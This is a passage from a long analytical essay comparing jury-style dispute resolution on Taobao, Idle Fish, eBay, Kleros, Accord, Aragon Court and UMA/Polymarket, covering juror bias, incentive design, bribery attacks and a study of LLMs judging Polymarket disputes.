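| Same average, but one case in five misleads everyone | 70% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| A case in which each juror is right 45% of the time | 45% | 43% | 36% | 29% |

In the second row, extra jurors soon stop helping because a large panel gets the misleading cases wrong almost every time. The last row shows what Taobao's sellers feared. If a seller deserves to win but shared sympathy for buyers makes each juror slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. AI jurors built on the same model can also share mistakes, so if volunteers let their agents vote for them, a panel of 13 people might provide only two or three independent opinions.

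A four-point bias reverses a verdict only when the jurors would otherwise be almost evenly divided. If 80% of them would side with Ana without the bias, she still wins whether it lowers that to 76% or raises it to 84%.

### How many verdicts the bias changed

To estimate how often that happened, Kwan and colleagues built a simulation. It starts with 35,308 jurors whose experience matches that of the real ones. Every day 190 new jurors join, some old ones leave and 1,000 cases arrive. Experienced jurors answer sooner, as they did on Taobao, and each vote depends on the case and on the juror's side and experience. Seven votes end a case. They ran the simulation 20 times, for 500 days each time.

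They then decided the same cases again as if every juror voted like a buyer, and once more as if every juror voted like a seller. If buyers are impartial and only sellers are biased, the bias changes 0.3% of verdicts. If only buyers are biased, it changes 2.2%, which they round to "no more than 2%". The true figure is probably between the two, since some of the bias on each side would cancel out. When the simulation included more close cases, the upper figure rose to 3.1%.

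In the worst case, 2.2% of the verdicts in the study, or about 13,400, would have wrongly gone against sellers. Sellers won only 38% of the simulated cases, so they would have lost about 5% of the cases they should have won. The estimate also assumes that a fair verdict lies somewhere between how buyers and sellers vote, so it would miss any prejudice the two groups shared, such as one against cheap goods.

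The simulation also tested remedies. Raising the threshold from seven votes to 16 more than doubled the number of votes per case but cut the effect of bias by only 4.5% to 17%, depending on which side was biased. Most experienced jurors had already voted, so the extra votes came from people with less experience and more bias. Doubling recruitment increased the effect of bias by 15% to 17%. New jurors tend to cast many votes on their first day and then stop, and those votes take up cases that experienced jurors would have judged.

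Sorting the cases worked much better. After five votes, the software checked for a three–two split, which occurred in about 18% of cases, and showed those cases only to jurors with at least 54,600 points. This reduced the effect of bias by 41% if buyers were the biased side and by 71% if sellers were, without adding votes. Used alone, however, it would give novices fewer cases to learn from. Another version also reserved the unanimous cases, about half of the total, for inexperienced jurors, who could do little harm there. This reduced the effect of bias almost as much and trained more jurors.

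A platform could adopt this rule immediately, because it needs only a count of votes and a record of experience. But even in the worst case, it would correct only about nine verdicts in 1,000.

Kwan and colleagues measured the jurors' bias but not the correctness of their verdicts. They say these disputes have no "correct outcome" to compare with, so they checked how often jurors agreed with the majority of the other jurors. Jurors did so 76% of the time, and experienced jurors did so more often. But jurors can agree and still be wrong, for example if all thirteen decide that "current" company records means the newest edition of a database, while every dealer in the trade means something else. Buyers and sellers on that jury would have voted the same way, so measuring the gap between them would not reveal the mistake. Comparing the jury's verdicts with those of trained staff on the same cases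 would have been more informative, and Kwan and colleagues suggest it for future research.

### What became of the jury

Sellers' complaints about in-group bias mattered more than the size of the bias. Kwan and colleagues report that in January 2018, partly because of these complaints, the Alibaba unit that supplied the disputes cut the number it sent to the jury by more than half. In February it stopped sending buyer–seller disputes altogether. An undated editor's note on Alizila confirms that the volunteers no longer settle customer disputes and instead give feedback that helps Taobao protect brands.

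Other accounts are harder to reconcile with this. Lin, who did the fieldwork in 2021, writes that the system broadly continues as before, and Liu describes it as widely used on Taobao by 2020. They may be referring to the jury's other work, such as hearing sellers' appeals against penalties. A Taobao buyer with a bad purchase today most likely has to deal with the company's staff.

Juries survived on Idle Fish, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, also known as Xianyu. Each side has 72 hours to submit evidence. The site then invites 17 random users with good credit scores to vote within 24 hours, and the side that gets nine votes wins. Lin cites a 2018 report that these juries settled more than half of the site's disputes, thousands a day. Users have complained that some jurors vote without reading the evidence and that many know little about the goods. In 2019 a Chinese court nevertheless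 treated an Idle Fish verdict as a fair reflection of how online traders behave, and reached the same decision as the jury.

Sellers may do better on Idle Fish than they did on Taobao. For *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 disputes to train and test AI jurors. They don't name the platform, but its juries have 17 volunteers, as Idle Fish's do. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases, even though buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers are professionals who know which evidence counts. That is doubtful if the platform is Idle Fish, because many sellers there are private individuals selling things they no longer want. Many users there also both buy and sell, so jurors may have less reason to favour one side. The process is slow, and Sun and colleagues say that finding the jurors usually takes several days.

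Serving on a jury may also lead people to trade more. In Fudan University's *Lecture of the Department of Information Management and Business Intelligence* (2026), Gen Li reported that users of a second-hand marketplace who served as jurors went on to trade 19% more than similar users who did not. Li attributes this largely to what jurors learn from the cases. But volunteers may be keener users whose trading was about to grow anyway, and matching them with non-jurors on past behaviour can't fully rule this out.

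Alibaba tried a far larger panel at Xianghubao, a scheme whose members shared the cost of one another's serious illnesses. A member whose claim the scheme had refused could appeal to the other members. A verdict needed at least 1,000 votes, and panels often had 100,000 people. By Condorcet's formula, a panel that large should almost never be wrong, but everyone on it read the same statement from the investigator, which typically explained why the scheme had refused the claim. If that statement was misleading, adding more voters did not make the verdict more reliable. Xianghubao closed in January 2022 because it no longer fitted government policy.

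Meituan, a food delivery company, and its restaurant review site Dianping began asking users in 2020 to judge disputes over reviews. Kwan and colleagues mention this but give no results.

eBay had tried the idea before any of them. Its Community Court in India, which ran from 2008 to 2011, heard only sellers who thought a buyer's negative rating was unfair. eBay picked 21 jurors at random from users it had invited, and if 11 of them agreed with the seller, it removed the rating, with no further appeal. It asked for six months' membership, a record of past purchases and a 97% approval rating. Lin blames the court's failure on these conditions and the need for an invitation. On eBay's forums, sellers complained that they had lost cases because too few jurors turned up to vote.

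## Kleros: anonymous jurors paid to agree with the majority

Kleros pays jurors who vote with the winning side and takes money from those who vote against it, whereas Taobao gave its jurors the same ten points whichever way they voted. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain and has decided disputes since 2019 without a staff of judges or a marketplace of its own. Anyone who buys its tokens can serve as a juror without giving a name. Agents that trade outside a platform like eBay have no company to hold the money and supply a judge, so this is one of the few kinds of arbiter open to them.

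### From deposit to ruling

Ana and Ben would have to agree on Kleros before anything went wrong. The Kleros design paper gives the example of a client and a freelancer whose contract says Kleros will settle any dispute. Ana's and Ben's agents could do the same and put the $40 in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

Would-be jurors stake Kleros's tokens, called PNK, by depositing them in one of its courts. When a case arrives, software draws a panel at random. Someone with twice the stake has twice the chance of being drawn for each seat, and a large holder can get several seats on the same panel. According to *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review written partly by people at Kleros, jurors don't have to prove who they are or what they know.

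After reading the evidence, the jurors vote in two steps so that late voters can't copy earlier votes. First, each juror submits a hash of their vote combined with a secret random number, and nobody can work out the vote from the hash. Once every juror has done this, or time has run out, they reveal their votes and numbers, and software checks them against the hashes.

If the panel is unanimous, the jurors share the fee. If it splits, the minority gets no fee and loses stake to the majority. The losing party can appeal to a panel of 2*N* + 1 jurors, where *N* is the size of the last one, so three jurors become seven and then 15. The software pays jurors or takes their stake only when no appeals are left, and it uses the final ruling to decide who was right in every round. A juror outvoted two to one can therefore be the only one of the three to earn anything if an appeal reverses the ruling.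 The smart contract then pays the winning party.

### A $2,000 case and a $40 one

In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) adapts this design to Solana, another blockchain, and works through a numerical example. Accord gives each juror at most one seat on a panel and lets each court choose its own tokens for stakes and fees. Schuh has tested it in simulations but reports no real cases yet.

A client has put $2,000 in escrow for web development and complains that the developer missed a milestone. Filing costs $20, of which $15 pays three jurors $5 each and $5 goes towards a reward for anyone who appeals successfully. Each juror has at least 1,000 tokens at stake. Two vote for a refund and one for paying the developer. Nobody appeals within 72 hours, so the ruling is final. The two jurors in the majority split the $15, getting $7 each because the software rounds down, and share the 200 tokens the third juror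 loses. The client gets the $2,000 back, along with the unused $5. The case takes about four days and costs $15 plus small transaction fees, less than 1% of the sum in dispute.

For Ana, the same $15 fee is 37.5% of the $40. Under Accord, the escrow program determines whether the loser repays the fee. If the loser doesn't, Ana gains $25 by winning and loses $15 otherwise, so she comes out ahead on average if her chance of winning is above 37.5%. A claim for the $4.80 of stale records would cost more than it could bring in.

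Accord does allow a partial award, because a court can ask jurors for a number and take the median. A panel could give Ana exactly $4.80, which neither eBay's staff nor Taobao's jury could do. But by default a juror's number must be within 1% of the final figure to count as agreeing with it, so if the median were $4.80, a juror who had rounded to $5 would lose stake.

Appeals become expensive quickly:

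| Panel | Jurors' fees | Bond | Paid in advance, with $5 for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors (filing) | $15 | none | $20 |
| 7 jurors (first appeal) | $35 | $35 | $75 |
| 15 jurors (second appeal) | $75 | $75 | $155 |
| 31 jurors (third and last) | $155 | $155 | $315 |

Suppose Ana loses, appeals once and wins. She has paid $95 and gets back the $35 bond and a $10 reward, so she has spent $50 to recover $40. That leaves her only $5 better off than if she had given up after the first ruling, which would have cost her $15. If she lost the appeal, she would lose at least another $35, so appealing makes sense only if she is almost certain to win. This matters because Kleros and Accord both rely on appeals as their main protection against mistakes and bribes.

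### Why paid jurors might vote for the truth

Kleros justifies its jury system by arguing that the right verdict is a Schelling point, the answer people choose when each tries to match the others without communicating.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that jurors want money and don't care who wins. Suppose a juror thinks that a given verdict has probability *p* of being the final one. In Schuh's version, voting for it is worth on average

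*p* × (fee + share of other jurors' lost stakes) − (1 − *p*) × own lost stake

The value rises with *p*, so the juror votes for the verdict that looks most likely to win. In Accord, a juror who doesn't vote loses as much as one who votes for the losing verdict.

For these payments to favour the right verdict, each juror must also believe that the others are more likely than not to recognise it from the evidence. The right verdict is then the most likely to win, so a selfish juror votes for it. Appeals are supposed to strengthen this incentive. If wrong rulings tend to be overturned, a juror does best by guessing what a much larger panel would decide.

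The assumption about other jurors is the weak one. Kleros ran into this problem in its 2018 pilot, which asked jurors whether pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of an internet joke. "Doge" was also the title of the chief magistrate of the Republic of Venice. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* explains that a juror who knew this might think a portrait of Doge Leonardo Loredan qualified, but vote against it because the other jurors probably didn't know any Venetian history.

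The pilot also included 11 pictures with both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The court's written policy asked only whether a picture contained a doge, and these did. Jurors accepted two of them early on and rejected the other nine, and over time they became steadily less willing to vote "doge". Kleros sees this as a precedent forming, which makes rulings predictable. But the jurors' answer is hard to reconcile with the written policy, and once they had settled on it, a juror who followed the policy would lose money.

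In Ana's case, a juror who has worked for a data company may know that sellers use "current" to mean the newest edition. If the other two jurors will probably take the word in its everyday sense, the expert's best vote is for Ana. Ben can reduce the problem by submitting proof of the trade's usage. Kleros found that evidence helped in its own case, where captions naming the Venetian doges helped them onto the list.

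Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, a 2022 critique by Jinzhe Tan, adds that what stands out to people depends on the time, the place and who they are. Tan suspected that jurors would settle on the simplest answer instead of the most correct one. Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replied in *Kleros* that crowds often beat experts and that jurors can post their analyses and argue on Telegram, a messaging service. The discussion may well improve verdicts, but it also lets jurors agree on an answer without each judging the evidence. Tan proposed comparing Kleros's verdicts with those of ordinary juries, and Sharma agreed.

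### Jurors who don't read the file

Reading evidence takes effort, and a juror is paid only for matching the others. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) models this mathematically. Each juror chooses how hard to study a case. More study makes well-informed jurors more likely to form the right opinion and misinformed jurors less likely to. Software then pays each juror according to how many others voted the same way.

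They prove that, under any such payment rule, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. If the other jurors vote at random, studying the file doesn't help a juror match them. They also prove that for every equilibrium in which the panel is usually right, there is another in which it is wrong just as often. If all the jurors voted against their own opinions, they would be paid just as much, because the software can check only whether votes match.

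Caragiannis and Schwartzbach are still fairly hopeful. A juror who usually agrees with past rulings has a reason to study the next case and vote honestly. If most jurors are well-informed and the payments are large enough, the panel will probably be right. So a court that starts well may stay good, but the payments don't encourage more accurate rulings in a court that starts badly.

AI gives lazy jurors a better strategy than voting at random. If they expect one another to paste the case file into the same popular AI model, the easiest way to match the majority is to vote as the model does. The model's answer then becomes the Schelling point, even when it is wrong.

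Kleros has looked for lazy voting in its pilot data. About 70% of all votes were "not doge", so a program might have tried giving that answer every time. Kleros calculated that such a program would have lost 49 more deposits than it won. Most rulings were unanimous, and a juror who sides with a unanimous panel wins no deposits. However, the calculation leaves out the fees that jurors earn for voting with the majority.

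Votes in the pilot were visible as soon as jurors cast them, so Kleros also checked whether jurors copied each other. A juror who copied would never vote for the losing side after the winning side had a majority. In 26 split rounds, 11 of the 35 losing votes were cast after that point. About 13 would be expected by chance, and the difference is too small to suggest copying.

None of this measures how often the jurors were right. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, worked out how often an arbiter can be wrong before an escrow stops rewarding honesty. In Schwartzbach's escrow, a buyer who complains bets a sum on winning, and the seller must either give the refund or bet the same amount. The winner gets their bet back and the loser forfeits theirs. For a price *x* and an arbiter that errs with probability *γ*, honesty pays best for both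 sides if the bet is between *xγ*/(1 − *γ*) and *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*. For a $40 purchase and an arbiter that is wrong 20% of the time, any bet from $10 to $160 works. At 40% the range shrinks to between about $27 and $60, and at 50% no bet works. An arbiter can therefore be quite unreliable and still discourage cheating, as long as it is right more than half the time.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

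Suppose the developer in the $2,000 case knows that the work is late and wants the jurors to release the money anyway. The computer scientist Andrew Miller found a way to bribe them that is cheaper than an ordinary bribe. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), a post by one of Ethereum's founders, explains it with a simple game in which a juror earns a fixed reward for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise.

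Say the reward is $5. The developer promises $6 to every juror who votes for release, payable only if release loses. A smart contract can hold the money, so the jurors don't have to trust the developer. Each juror then faces these payoffs:

| | Most others vote for a refund | Most others vote for release |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for a refund | $5 | $0 |
| Vote for release, no bribe | $0 | $5 |
| Vote for release, with the bribe | $6 | $5 |

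The juror should vote with the others if there is no bribe, but the bribe makes a vote for release pay more however the others vote. Every selfish juror therefore votes for release, release wins, and the developer owes nothing.

Stakes raise the bribe the developer has to promise. In Schuh's example, if a token is worth $1, a juror who votes for release while the other two vote for a refund loses $200 and misses a $5 fee, so the bribe must exceed $205. But a three-member panel that rules for a refund can contain at most one vote for release, so the developer risks paying only one bribe to win $2,000.

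Kleros's strongest defence is the appeal. If the client appeals, the developer has to repeat the offer to seven new jurors, then 15, then 31. If a refund finally wins, the developer owes everyone who took the offer in any round, which could total more than $8,000 for 40 people. An attacker who pays ordinary bribes needs a majority on each of the four panels, which means bribing 30 jurors (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) at $205 or more each, for a total of at least $6,150.

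This protection depends on how much jurors stake, and Schuh's example uses a larger stake than is common. Elsewhere in the paper, Schuh says jurors commonly risk two to ten times their fee, which here would be $10 to $50 instead of $200. The 30 bribes would then cost between $450 and $1,650, less than the money in escrow. Schuh says applications should file only disputes worth less than the cost of corrupting a court, which would exclude the $2,000 case at those stakes.

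The defence also works only if the victim keeps appealing, which in the example means paying in $545 over three appeals. Schuh admits that an attacker can pay the victim to give up. With $40 at stake, Ana has so little to gain by appealing that the attacker would seldom need to. A seller with thousands of small disputes could write one contract that makes the conditional offer to the jurors in all of them.

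Kleros makes the conditional bribe more expensive by dividing the losing jurors' stakes among the winners. Suppose 15 of 31 jurors take the bribe and lose. The 16 honest jurors split those 15 stakes and nearly double their money, so the bribe has to exceed that gain too. Jurors could even agree that just under half of them would vote for the bribed side and collect the bribe, while the rest made sure that side lost. Buterin doubts this agreement would hold, because each juror would gain by switching to the bribed side, which would then win.

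If an attacker buys most of the tokens, appeals no longer help. Kleros's last resort is for honest holders to fork the token, which means starting a new version of it and leaving the attacker with the old one. Accord has no fork. Schuh argues that a corrupted court's tokens would collapse in price while the attacker still held them. That makes sense for a token people use only in that court, but Schuh also allows stakes in USDC, a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency whose price wouldn't move.

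Secret voting keeps others from seeing how jurors vote, but jurors can still sell their votes and prove how they voted by showing the briber the secret number. Kleros (2026) reports in its yearly update that it has added Shutter Network, a vote-privacy service, to the new version of its court. Schuh proposes penalising any juror who discloses a vote early and using the penalty to reward whoever reports it, so that a briber would have to rely on jurors' word.

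Kleros is also studying penalties that vary with the difficulty of a case, judged by how other jurors assess it. An honest juror would risk less on an unclear case like Ana's. But a bribe has to make up for the stake a juror might lose, so a smaller penalty would make jurors in unclear cases cheaper to bribe. Kleros says its results suggest that the system would still be secure.

It is unclear how much the bribery argument matters in practice. Buterin noted that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough of the people who run it are honest. Attackers tried bribing jurors in the doge pilot, and Kleros reports that the system resisted fairly well. But those jurors were voting on pictures of dogs, with much less at stake than in a dispute over a $2,000 invoice.

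### What Kleros has actually decided

Sharma counted 1,365 Kleros disputes and 779 jurors in late 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023. Schuh gives a conservative "more than 1,000" since 2019. Taobao's jury handled about ten thousand times as many cases as Kleros.

Most of the known growth is in the Curation Court, which had heard 508 disputes by the start of 2026, 235 of them in 2025. It handles disputes over public lists, such as labels showing who runs a blockchain address. Anyone can submit or challenge an entry, and jurors compare challenged entries with the list's written rules. These cases are more like checking whether the right goods arrived than deciding what "current" meant.

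Consumer complaints are rarer. Lemon, a financial technology company with a cryptocurrency exchange, had sent Kleros nearly 120 cases by early 2026. Researchers have since rerun some of them with AI models as judges. In Argentina, the Lavalle district of Mendoza province used Kleros for three official consumer and neighbourhood disputes, with the support of the province's Supreme Court. The city of Junín's consumer office sent it nearly 15 cases. Kleros reports high satisfaction among Lemon's customers but publishes no survey with the claim. A new Argentine rule may help settle whether the rulings are legally binding.

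Kleros's design paper describes a hypothetical software developer in Nairobi who earns a couple of thousand dollars a year by judging cases on the bus. At Accord's $5 a case, the developer would have to judge about 400 cases a year to earn that much, not counting stakes won from other jurors. The whole Curation Court heard fewer cases than that in 2025.

Kleros has also opened a court meant for AI jurors, with its own rules and fees, and run some test cases in it. The new version of its main court is still in beta. In February, Kleros was working through the findings of a security audit (Kleros, 2026).

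### Who holds the stakes

There is little independent evidence on how much jurors agree. In Kleros's own pilot data, up to dispute 148, only 16 first votes split two to one, excluding cases where someone was offering bribes. High agreement is expected from jurors paid to agree, so it is weak evidence that they were right.

Jurors with larger stakes are likely to get more seats on a panel. Schuh calculates that someone with 40% of a court's stake would control a three-seat panel in 35% of cases and a 31-seat panel in only 13%. With 60% of the stake, the chances are 65% and 87%. Appeals go to larger panels, so they protect a court against a large minority holder but make control more likely for someone with more than half the stake.

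Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, write that people who can afford more tokens often dominate Kleros's juror pools, and that some treat serving as a way to earn a return on their tokens. They also think small courts are open to coordinated voting. They give no figures, although the stakes are public and anyone could add them up. Finding out how many accounts belong to one person is much harder.

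A 2022 dispute over an insurance claim shows why that matters. In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, a claimant alleged that linked accounts had cast more than 51% of the votes in several rounds and rejected the claim, and that the accounts belonged to a Kleros insider with money in the insurance pool. This is only an accusation, from someone who also had a stake in the result. In *Transparency report for $PNK*, a thread on Kleros's forum, a user quoted the explanation that holders had been urged to stake more tokens to keep out a hostile trader. The user found this reasonable but asked why nobody had announced it. The explanation accounts for the larger stakes but not for whether anyone voted on a claim against a pool that held their own money.

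Kleros's theory assumes that jurors don't care who wins. A court would exclude a judge who had money in the case, but a system like Kleros has no trusted party who could screen out jurors with an interest in the outcome, as *Decentralized justice* acknowledges.

### Aragon Court

Aragon made software for organisations that token holders run through smart contracts, and it built Aragon Court, which worked the same way as Kleros, to settle their disputes. The court had decided fewer than 50 cases by March 2023. By that October, according to *Decentralized justice*, nobody was maintaining it.

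The Aragon Association, which backed the project, dissolved itself in November 2023. Blockworks' *Aragon Association to dissolve, make 86K ETH redeemable* (2023) reports that it blamed "shaky foundations" in its own structure, after token holders had threatened to sue it for breach of contract. The association gave no separate reason for the court's end. The court was already idle by then, so the most likely cause is that it had too few disputes.

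Jurors join a court like this for the fees, so it needs cases to attract them. Sharma concedes that collusion is more likely when the pool of jurors is small. A new court for AI agents would face both problems at the start, when a few large token holders could fill most of the seats.

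## UMA and Polymarket: a vote weighted by money

Kleros gives each dispute to a few jurors whom software picks at random. Like Kleros, UMA (Universal Market Access) runs on a blockchain and rewards voters for siding with the majority, but every holder of its token can vote on every dispute, with one vote per token. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, sends its contested results to UMA.

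### How a bet gets its result

A Polymarket bettor buys shares in "yes" or "no". A winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so a "yes" share that costs 9 cents implies about a 9% chance of "yes". The smart contract that holds the money can't detect what happened in the world, so someone has to supply the answer.

Anyone may propose an answer by putting down a deposit, typically $750, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which Kota (2026) puts at between two hours and two days in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. According to NexusFi, a website for traders, a challenger must also put down $750, and whichever side is wrong loses its deposit.

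On Polymarket, a first challenge normally leads only to a new proposal. A second sends the question to the token holders, who have 48 to 96 hours to vote (Devor 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). An answer needs 65% of the votes to win, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. There is no appeal, and the contract pays out automatically.

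Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had needed a vote in the previous year, so the deposits settle nearly everything cheaply. They would not suit Ana, because she would be risking $750 to recover $40 and would have to be 95% sure of winning, leaving aside any reward for a successful challenge.

Counting tokens also gives a large holder far more power than a random draw does. In a court that draws its panels at random, like Schuh's Accord, someone with 25% of the tokens would control a three-seat panel in about 16% of cases and a 31-seat panel in about 0.1%, and couldn't know in advance which cases those would be. At UMA, the same person would have 25% of the vote in every dispute, and more if some holders didn't vote. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how decentralised prediction markets work, five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than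 the 65% needed to decide a case.

### The mineral deal

In March 2025 bettors traded about $7 million of shares on whether Ukraine would agree to a US deal over its minerals before April. No deal existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the outcome, someone else challenged it, and the token holders voted "yes". The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March.

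This was not a hard question, and the voters could have given a suitable answer, "too early". Liu and colleagues found that this is UMA's most common ruling, accounting for 1,792 of the 3,323 votes they collected.

Schuh writes that one holder with about 25% of the voting power changed the result. Since 25% is well short of 65%, others must have voted the same way. One possible reason, according to *SoK*, is that when a large holder openly backs a wrong answer early on, other voters may be afraid to vote for the right one, because voters in the minority lose tokens. UMA keeps votes secret until the end, but voters can still announce theirs on Discord, the chat service where they debate cases.

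The holder's exact share is uncertain. A CoinDesk report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, traced the vote to an account called BornTooLate.eth with about 1.3 million tokens. That is 25% of the vote only if voters used about 5.2 million tokens in total, so the holder may have used other accounts.

CoinDesk found no sign that anyone made much money from the vote, but someone could have. At 9 cents a share, $10,000 buys about 111,000 "yes" shares, which pay $111,000 once the voters say "yes".

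Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but paid no refunds. According to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, it conceded that the market had closed too soon but denied that this was a "market failure", which would have justified refunds. Yet Polymarket had refunded traders in 2024, when it disagreed with UMA's voters over whether Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in a cryptocurrency. DL News quoted UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, calling that question "really ambiguous". Polymarket alone made both decisions, and it refunded traders over an ambiguous question but not over a plain mistake.

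### Zelenskyy's jacket

The other dispute of 2025 was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wore a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Traders exchanged $242 million of shares on the question, but that figure counts a share again each time somebody resells it, so the sum that finally changed hands was smaller. The rules left the answer to a "consensus of credible reporting". In June Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some people called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie.

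UMA's holders voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Proposal | Against "yes" | For "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% ("no suit yet") | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% ("no suit yet" or "no") | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 93.25% ("no") | 5.44% |

On 8 July the market closed at "no", and holders of "yes" lost their money. Traders accused large holders of manipulating the vote, as The Defiant reports in *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. It seems unlikely that one holder swung it, because without a holder of 25% who voted "no", the final vote would still have been about 91% for "no". A small group is harder to rule out, because 93% of the tokens could belong to very few people.

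A better explanation is precedent. In May UMA's voters had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, and anyone trying to match the majority in July could go by that ruling. Kleros's jurors settled on an answer to the pictures of a dog with a cat in much the same way. The traders still had a good argument, since under the rules the answer depended on what the press was reporting, and many outlets had written that Zelenskyy wore a suit. Lambur defended the voters, telling Craig, a DL News reporter, that they had a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the long-run health of the system.

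A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises a more general objection to both UMA and Kleros. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would settle to save the cost of a ruling, so the cases that reach a vote tend to have no obvious answer for honest voters to converge on. UMA's many "too early" rulings count against this, because those cases usually have a clear answer. But the objection applies better to Ana and Ben, who would be arguing with each other over their own money, than to Polymarket, where strangers propose and challenge answers.

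### Voters with bets of their own

Polymarket calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter" on its website, but holders can bet on the questions they decide. Devor randomly sampled 50 markets that had gone to a vote over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the result, and all of these voters voted for the side they had bet on. Lambur replied that these votes were too small to change any outcome.

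Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty. Someone who sincerely thinks Zelenskyy's jacket was not a suit will bet on "no" and vote "no". But nobody can tell this voter from one who votes "no" to win the bet.

Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The analysis found voters with a direct stake in only about one in five disputes, compared with Devor's 72%. Differences in the samples and in how accounts were traced may explain the gap, and both counts miss voters who bet through accounts that haven't been linked to them.

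Voters can also profit by announcing their votes. In March 2026, a $12 million market on whether President Trump would speak to Xi Jinping that month rose to 96.5% "yes", apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a "yes" on Discord. Anyone who bought "yes" shortly before the announcement could have sold at a profit regardless of the final ruling.

UMA takes tokens from voters in the minority. Polymarket says this deters dishonest votes, but a dishonest majority loses no tokens and collects some from the honest voters. Its only cost is a possible fall in the token's price if people lose faith in UMA. In May 2026 all the UMA tokens in circulation were worth roughly $46 million. Liu and colleagues compared the money still at stake in each of 3,029 challenged markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The money at stake was greater in 24 of them.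 This comparison overstates the attacker's likely gain, since nobody holds every winning share. It also overstates the cost for existing holders, who already own their votes.

### What Polymarket has changed

After the mineral dispute, Polymarket promised clearer rules. The most visible change since then is that it explains its rules more forcefully, sometimes during a dispute. In the Trump–Xi market, it posted a note saying there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken, although Trump had told reporters they had. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market closed at "no".

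It did the same in June 2026 in a market on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. Strategy had sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and UMA's voters upheld "no". One trader complained that the note had left the voters no choice.

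Such notes make rulings easier to predict and help voters resist a rogue token holder, because every voter knows what the others have read. They also make the token vote close to a ruling by Polymarket, which can still say that the voters decided. That is awkward when the bet concerns Polymarket itself. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that in December 2025 traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of the year, and that the question went to a token vote.

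The notes have not stopped the disputes. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first part of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant (2026). Some of that increase must come from Polymarket running more markets. But unclear wording and concentrated votes were still problems in June. A $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities, and nine holders had half the votes, as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

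A lawsuit in July alleged that Polymarket's way of settling results was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA. The company is also testing contracts that can use different sources of answers, which Smith (2026) calls "modular oracles" in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*. The contracts would presumably make it easier to replace UMA elsewhere.

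### Five AI models on 259 disputes

An AI model might seem a better judge because it has no bets. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 challenged Polymarket markets that had since closed. They gave each model web access and told it to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

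| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

All five models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. For comparison, a program that always answered "yes" would have matched about 56% of the yes-or-no rulings that Liu and colleagues collected.

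These figures measure agreement with UMA, and UMA can be wrong. A model that correctly concluded there was no mineral deal in March 2025 would have been marked wrong. Suppose UMA rules correctly in 90% of such disputes and each has two possible answers. DeepSeek could then be right in anywhere from 80% of them, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to more than 99%, if it avoided them all.

The interesting cases are therefore the ones where the models and UMA disagreed, 27 for DeepSeek and 74 for the weakest model. Wen and colleagues count these cases but don't examine them, so nobody knows how many of the 27 were DeepSeek's mistakes, how many were UMA's and how many had no clear answer. If people with no bets on the outcomes had reviewed those 27, we would have learned far more about AI judges than we did from the 232 cases where DeepSeek and UMA agreed.

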